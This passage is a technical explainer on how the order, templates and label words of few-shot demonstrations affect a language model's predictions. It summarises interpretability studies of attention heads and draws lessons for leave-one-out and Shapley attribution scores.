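Both the wording of the template and its repetition contribute to performance. When the same random strings replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" in every demonstration, Llama 33B fell from 81.6% to 68.2% and Llama 7B from 74.8% to 15.5%, while the smaller OpenLlama 3B lost only 5 points. When the strings differed between demonstrations, the four models lost another 4 to 25 points. A consistent template is a safe choice, but how much it helps has to be measured for each model.

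Finally, Bai and colleagues also hid the label tokens, so the query could attend only to the template and the instruction. Llama 33B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 31.0% on the 14 classes of DBPedia, but only from 80.5% to 77.3% on the four news topics. The instruction lists the possible labels in both tasks, so the model didn't need the demonstrations to identify them. How much accuracy depends on attention to the label tokens therefore varies with the task, even for the same model and format.

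### Order and position

The order of the demonstrations can matter as much as their content. In Liu's balanced prompts, each random seed put the same eight demonstrations in a different order. Pythia-1B's accuracy was 56% with a spread of 35 points between seeds, and Llama-3.2-1B's was 51% with a spread of 39. For Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six models, the spread was only 7 points.

The label of the last demonstration can determine the prediction. Liu started with eight demonstrations labelled "cat" and replaced one with a correct "dog" example. Replacing the last demonstration raised accuracy on dog queries from 0% to 100%, while replacing the first had no effect. Liu recommends ending a prompt with a correct demonstration of a different class. However, a model that simply repeats the last label would also score 100% on dog queries, and it would get every cat query wrong. Following the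 recommendation could replace one bias with another, so it needs testing on both classes.

Models can also follow a pattern in the labels. When the labels alternated between "cat" and "dog", accuracy in Pythia models with at least one billion weights was 72 to 81 points lower than with shuffled orders. The models more likely continued the pattern with "cat" than repeated the last label, "dog", because repeating it would have been right for a dog query.

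The labels in the running example alternate too: "foo", "bar", "foo", "bar". A model that repeats the last label would answer "bar", and one that continues the pattern would answer "foo". Moving D4 to the front would keep the alternation but reverse both predictions, so it couldn't separate the two effects. Four orders can:

| Order | Labels | Last label | Next label if they alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
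| D1, D2, D3, D4 | foo, bar, foo, bar | bar | foo |
| D1, D3, D2, D4 | foo, foo, bar, bar | bar | no alternation |
| D2, D1, D4, D3 | bar, foo, bar, foo | foo | bar |
| D2, D4, D1, D3 | bar, bar, foo, foo | foo | no alternation |

Comparing the first two orders tests the effect of alternation while D4 stays last. Comparing the second order with the fourth tests the effect of the last label. Repeating the test with D2 and D4 swapped, and D1 and D3 swapped, would help separate the effect of the labels' positions from that of the particular sentences.

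Later demonstrations do not always have more influence. Qiu and colleagues placed 24 edited demonstrations either at the start of the 32 or at the end, next to the query:

| Model | First 24 edited | Last 24 edited | Random 24 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.1% | 77.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

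Llama 2 7B did worse when the edited demonstrations were closest to the query, which Qiu and colleagues present as a sign that smaller models are sensitive to recent examples. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B instead did worse when the edited demonstrations came first, even though the eight closest to the query were ordinary. The order made no difference to the largest model's performance, but the edited sentences didn't affect it either, so this test can't show whether that model has a position effect.

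We therefore can't generalise an attribution computed on one order to others. In the running example, D4's leave-one-out score combines the effects of its content and its last position. It also reflects the label pattern, because removing D4 changes the next label in the pattern from "foo" to "bar".

A claim about the demonstration itself requires repeating the attribution over several orders and reporting the spread as well as the average. With four demonstrations, leave-one-out in all 24 orders takes at most 120 runs. With 16, leave-one-out in a random sample of 20 orders takes 340. If a demonstration's score changes sign between orders, the average alone is misleading, and it is better to report which positions and neighbouring labels occur with each sign.

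## How the model uses demonstrations internally

To explain why scores change with the order of the demonstrations, or why two similar demonstrations both score low, we have to look at the model's computation between prompt and answer. Researchers trace this computation through the model's components and call the result a circuit. Tracing one takes months and full access to the model, so it isn't a practical way to explain a single label. But the circuits traced so far in small models explain many of the odd scores that prompt-level methods produce.

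### Copying activations between paired prompts

The main tool is patching, which copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It works best when the two prompts match token for token except in one span, because each position in one prompt then has a counterpart in the other.

Suppose the running example has a margin of 1.39 nats, and changing "cold" to "fresh" in D2 lowers it to 0.39. We run the changed prompt and save some of the vectors at D2's "bar". Then we run the original prompt again and overwrite the same vectors with the saved ones. If the margin falls to 0.59, those vectors carry 80% of the effect:

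$$\text{share carried} = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}} = \frac{1.39 - 0.59}{1.39 - 0.39} = 0.80$$

Gao and Gao prove that a patch copying the keys and values at all the changed positions, in every layer, reproduces the whole effect in any transformer, even an untrained one. Every other position then receives exactly what it would have received in the changed prompt. A patch is informative only if it is narrower, for example if it covers a few layers or copies the keys without the values.

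A patch can also shift a model's prediction without transferring the information being tested. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that a seven-billion-parameter model needs for arithmetic with clock times. Copying one head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. Copying it from another subtraction prompt raised the same answer by 1.34 nats, so the patch had transferred something general about the prompt rather than "addition". Other controls include patching random heads and, as in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), taking the activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens.

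### What a label position stores

Gao and Gao used paired prompts to trace few-shot classification in the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the label positions work as a lookup table. By the middle layers, the vector at each label token holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. At the last arrow, later heads compare the query's class with the stored classes, attend to the matching labels and copy them.

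In the running example, the label token of D2 would hold both "bar" and something like "complaint", and the label token of D1 would hold "foo" and something like "praise". Because the query is a complaint, the later heads attend to the labels of D2 and D4 and copy "bar".

Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt changes each sentence's label but not its class. The attention heads should therefore attend to the same positions as before but copy the other label, so the effect of the exchange should run through the value vectors. In Qwen3-4B, the value vectors at the label positions in layers 21–29 carried 86% of the effect. Four heads share each set of keys and values, so those layers contain 72 sets, and three of these sets carried about half of the effect.

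Swapping a demonstration's sentence for one of the other class should instead change where the heads attend, so its effect should come through the keys. This swap lowered Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats, and patching the keys at the label positions in layers 21–29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. (The paper's text attributes the 2.35 to keys, but an appendix table labels it as keys and values together.) A separate test of the eight heads that match classes most sharply supports the claim about keys. Patching their keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching their values raised it by 0.10. In the same-class control, no patch moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats.

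The swap had a much smaller effect in both SmolLM3 (0.33 nats) and Llama. Patching Llama one band of layers at a time still showed the effect in the middle layers, as the account predicts.

About twenty heads in Qwen's middle layers write the class into the label positions, and none of them accounts for more than 5% of the effect. They can only write information that the model has already computed about the sentence. Some classes, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, never became usable, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the vectors by hand, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%. Low scores for every demonstration may therefore mean that the model doesn't represent the feature that separates the classes.

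### Matching the query to the stored classes

Gao and Gao call the heads that do the lookup readers, and found about ninety of them in Qwen. Each one divides its attention between the matching labels, the other labels, the attention sink and the rest of the prompt. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match the query's class, a simple model of the share that goes to matching labels is

$$\text{share} = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r}$$

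Here $L$ is a matching label's comparison score relative to a non-matching one, and $r$ covers the sink and everything else. The running example has $N = 4$ and $n = 2$. For a head with $L = 2$ and $r = 10$, the two matching labels get 0.55 of the attention, or 0.28 each. Removing D2 shifts part of its label's attention to D4's label, which then gets 0.38. The head's total attention to matching labels therefore falls by only 31%, although half of those labels are gone. This is one source of the overlap that makes leave-one-out scores too low.

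After fitting the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations, Gao and Gao reproduced the share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads. The same constants predicted the share fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07. They failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15 and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads.

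Each head gave the matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention. One head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so each label's share fell from 0.030 to 0.021. In a long prompt, adding a demonstration of the right class therefore mostly takes attention from the other demonstrations of that class. Each of them can then have a small leave-one-out score even if together they determine the answer.

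### Retrieval depends on a repeated label

Qwen retrieved the right label more often when the prompt contained more demonstrations per class. It did so about 20% of the time with one, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The 20% is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels because the model often answered with neither.

Retrieval depends on whether any label in the prompt repeats. The model can retrieve a label that appears only once if another label appears twice. Gao and Gao traced this to sixteen heads in the early layers, which attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20–23 collect the result at the last arrow, where it forms a signal that lowers the reader heads' comparison score for the attention sink. Without a repeated label, the sink gets the highest score. In that case, one reader head put 0.91 of its attention on the first token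 of the prompt.

Gao and Gao tested this by adding the signal artificially to prompts in which every label was different. At its natural strength, the signal lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers, while a random signal of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. The effect on the answer was less clear. They had predicted that the signal at natural strength would raise the margin in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. It did in three, by 0.95 to 1.75 nats, but the gain in the four-billion-parameter model was only 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. Doubling the signal in that model increased the gain to 0.78.

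The gate, the paper's name for this mechanism, is also weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Disabling the sixteen early heads weakened the signal in all three models, but the margin changed as predicted only in Qwen. Those heads probably have other functions as well.

The gate may exist because looking up the label is not always the right strategy. Gao and Gao trained a tiny transformer from scratch on the same task, and no gate formed in six runs where lookup always was the right strategy. When they changed the training so that prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

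### Heads that suppress the latest label

The reader heads favour later labels. In Qwen, the last label's comparison score is 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first's. About two dozen other heads counteract this by lowering the probability of the most recent label. Disabling 24 of them biased the model toward whichever label came last and raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, whereas disabling 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

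This balance may explain why experiments on demonstration order give mixed results. Reordering the demonstrations left Qwen's margin unchanged when averaged over many prompts, but moved it by more than a nat on half of them. The two tendencies cancel on average but not on every prompt. A model with weaker suppression would favour the last label.

It isn't known how training sets the strength of these heads. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, since a preference for recent labels lowers accuracy on such prompts. But the heads ended up about as strong as they did after fine-tuning on short prompts.

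### Many small contributions

No attention head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. In practice more heads contribute. When the query's class changes, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in the margin and 46 account for 80%.

Testing heads one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group, just as leave-one-out can miss the effect of overlapping demonstrations. In Llama, disabling any single head in the upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Disabling the 24 that looked most like suppressing heads raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

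The readers are also not interchangeable. Disabling 17 of the 20 strongest lowered Qwen's margin by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that. Disabling the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions lowered the margin by 0.16 nats, with an interval that includes zero, compared with the 0.3 to 0.5 nats predicted from those contributions.

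Much of the readers' influence is indirect, passing through later heads and feed-forward blocks. Copying the outputs of twenty readers from a class-flipped prompt lowered the margin by 1.08 nats. When Gao and Gao stopped the later components from responding to the change, the effect shrank to 0.39 nats. So multiplying a reader's attention weight by its direct effect on the labels, as some attention-based scores do, would capture only about a third of what these heads contribute. In Llama, the same test did not reduce the effect, so the readers there seem to affect the answer directly.

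The number of heads involved also depends on the model. Liu studied why Pythia-1B, which has only 128 heads, copies the label when all the demonstrations share one. Liu patched in activations from a prompt with the same query and correct labels. No single head was a bottleneck either, but four heads accounted for most of the effect.

The choice of what replaces a disabled head's output can distort the result. Gao and Gao kept 79 heads active at the last arrow and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from another prompt. The 79 heads seemed to do 0.49 nats better than the intact model, but the other prompt contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so it supplied evidence for the right answer. With a properly matched prompt, they did 0.28 nats worse than the intact model. An attribution method that replaces activations can go wrong in the same way if its reference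 prompt is too similar to the original.

### Label words that already mean something

Made-up labels force the model to rely on the demonstrations. Gao and Gao also tested ordinary words, using labels such as "animal" and "food" with twelve demonstrations, once with the labels correct and once with them swapped. In both versions, the margin measures how much the model favors the label that the demonstrations support over the other one. Half the sum of the two margins is the contribution of the demonstrations, and half the difference is the contribution of the words' meanings. Qwen3-4B had margins of 5.40 nats with correct labels and 0.35 nats with swapped labels, so the demonstrations contributed 2.87 nats and the words' meanings 2.52.

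| Qwen3 model | Follows the demonstrations | Follows the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 |

Nearly half of the margin in these models thus comes from what the label words mean. Attributing the whole margin to the pairings in the prompt would greatly overstate what the model learned from them. Instruction tuning increased both parts by a factor of about 2.5 and hardly changed the balance between them.

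### Task signals that nearly add up

Other studies focus on the task rather than the label. In many few-shot prompts, such as a list of countries with their capitals, the demonstrations all follow the same rule, which the model has to infer. Some attention heads at the last position produce a vector that represents this rule, called a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream of a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task.

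Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find function-vector heads. Their method averages a head's output over ordinary prompts for a task, then shuffles the labels in those prompts so they no longer show the rule. If inserting the average output into a shuffled prompt makes the right answer more probable, the head carries information about the task. In 12 models with up to seven billion weights, disabling the heads with the largest such effect lowered few-shot accuracy substantially. The paper also tested induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models above a billion weights, disabling these did little more than disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed intact.

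Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how much each demonstration contributes to the function vector. They let the last position attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query, which gives a vector $v_i$ for that demonstration, and then approximated the full vector as

$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ is tied to a position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In the main tests on Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means identical directions). Adding it to a prompt without demonstrations also restored most of the real vector's effect. In a small check with 20 demonstrations on two sizes of Gemma 2, the similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

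When Wang and colleagues built the sum from the demonstrations of other prompts for the same task, the similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.925 for the prompt's own demonstrations. Most of the direction therefore comes from what all demonstrations of a task share, and a smaller part from the particular demonstrations in the prompt.

The result gives some support to methods that assign each demonstration one score, but contributions that add up inside the model needn't have additive effects on the margin. Later layers still process the vector, and softmax converts their output into probabilities. Removing a demonstration can also change how much the others contribute.

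### Where heads look and what they copy

That last effect is strongest when some demonstrations are ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for example, "make → made" shows the rule, but "let → let" also fits the rule "copy the word". Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one and compared the normal model with a version in which demonstrations could not attend to one another. In prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 61% of the attention that function-vector heads gave to demonstrations in the normal model, compared with 32% in the restricted version, which is close to their 30% share of the demonstrations.

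The exchange of information between demonstrations could help by changing where the heads at the last position look, or by changing what they copy from there. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a two-by-two test. They took the query and key vectors (where a head looks) and, independently, the value vectors (what it copies) from either the normal or the restricted model. For each of the four combinations, they extracted a function vector and measured the accuracy it gave on prompts without demonstrations. These numbers are invented:

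| | Restricted values | Normal values |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted queries and keys | 40% | 45% |
| Normal queries and keys | 65% | 75% |

Changing where the heads attend adds 25 points with restricted values and 30 with normal ones, an average of 27.5. Changing the values they copy adds 5 points before the attention change and 10 after it, an average of 7.5. These averages are the Shapley values of the two changes, and they sum to the total gain of 35 points.

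In the real experiments, a contribution counted if it was at least five points. Across six models and five ambiguous tasks, the heads' attention patterns contributed in 146 of 180 settings. The content they copied contributed in 56, and was the only contributor in three. On ordinary tasks, neither reached five points in 48 of 90 settings. So when demonstrations conflict, attention contains information about which ones resolve the conflict, at least in heads that carry the task signal.

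### Circuits differ between tasks

Gao and Gao's reader heads select demonstrations that match the query's class, but this doesn't hold for every few-shot prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 on five tasks, including capitals, past tenses and capitalisation. Replacing the query or key vectors at the last position with ones from other prompts for the same task hardly changed accuracy, so the heads were not selecting demonstrations by their similarity to the query.

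The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In a prompt of countries and capitals, every pair shows the whole rule, so none is especially relevant to a question about Peru. In a classification prompt with made-up labels, the model can work out the label for a complaint only from other complaints or by ruling out the label for praise.

Bakalova and colleagues also explain one case in which wrong labels do little harm. On a task that matched athletes to sports, the model used the demonstrations only to learn that the inputs were people and the answers were sports. It kept over 90% of its accuracy when the researchers patched in mismatched pairs. On the other four tasks, the model failed the same test.

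Their work on ambiguous demonstrations tested prompts in which seven of the ten past-tense pairs were ambiguous. The full model got 95% right, but only 56% when each demonstration's label could receive information only from its own input. The clear demonstrations had to take in information from the ambiguous ones to override them. Even replacing the clear ones' vectors with vectors from prompts in which every pair was clear made accuracy drop sharply. Deleting an ambiguous pair therefore removes its evidence and also changes the information that later pairs store.

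All of these studies use short answers and open models with at most 27 billion weights. Gao and Gao traced their circuit in base models doing two-way classification of short sentences, with up to twelve demonstrations. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the heads from the 4-billion-weight base model still retrieved labels after instruction tuning. Nobody has traced a comparable circuit in a leading commercial model, and one that reasons before answering might use its demonstrations quite differently.

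### What this means for attribution scores

The model attends to D2's label, "bar", because D2 is a complaint, so attention to a label partly reflects the sentence before it. An attention map would highlight "bar" and barely highlight "arrived cold", although changing "cold" to "fresh" would redirect the attention. This may be why hiding content words from the query reduces accuracy so little. Measuring how much a label and its sentence each contribute requires changing them separately.

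High attention to a label can also make the model less likely to predict it, as in the suppressing heads. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used prompts in which one demonstration followed a different rule from the rest, such as a different arithmetic operation. How much a head attended to a demonstration correlated only weakly with how much its output changed when they corrupted that demonstration. In late layers, they found heads whose support for the right answer dropped sharply when a single demonstration was corrupted. Disabling five to ten of these heads improved accuracy in all four models, by a relative 0.9% to 10.3%, whereas disabling random heads lowered it.

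One head's attention map, however clear, explains very little of the answer. If no head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, any single head accounts for at most about 15% of a 1.3-nat margin, not counting its effect through later layers. It is better to measure the combined effect of a group of heads chosen on other prompts, and compare it with the effect of random heads from the same layers.

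The gate creates a problem for methods that remove demonstrations at random, as linear surrogates do. Some of the reduced prompts will contain no repeated label, and retrieval may then shut off for all the remaining demonstrations at once. If a prompt has $k$ demonstrations of each of two labels and each stays with probability 1/2, the chance that no label repeats is

$$\left(\frac{k+1}{2^k}\right)^2$$

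In the running example, which has two demonstrations of each label, 56% of the random prompts contain no repeated label, so the model may not be using its demonstrations when it is measured on them. The share falls to 10% with four demonstrations of each label and 1.2% with six. A Shapley calculation has the same problem with its smallest sets. Leave-one-out avoids it here because any three of the four demonstrations include a repeated label.

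Shutting off retrieval can make a demonstration appear to support a label other than its own. Suppose that D1 and D4 alone produce a margin of zero because neither "foo" nor "bar" repeats. Adding D3 makes "foo" repeat, which activates the readers, and they locate the complaint in D4. If the margin for "bar" rises to 0.8 nats, comparing the prompts with and without D3 attributes 0.8 nats of support for "bar" to D3, although its own label is "foo".

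In short prompts, it is safer to keep all the labels and replace only the sentences, for example with neutral ones of the same length. The labels then still repeat, and the scores measure what each sentence contributes. If whole demonstrations must be removed, one can discard the reduced prompts in which no label repeats, or fit them separately. How much this matters depends on the model, which one can check quickly by giving every demonstration a different label and counting how often the model still answers with one of those labels. Llama did so on two thirds of such prompts and Qwen on a tenth, so the correction matters much more for Qwen.
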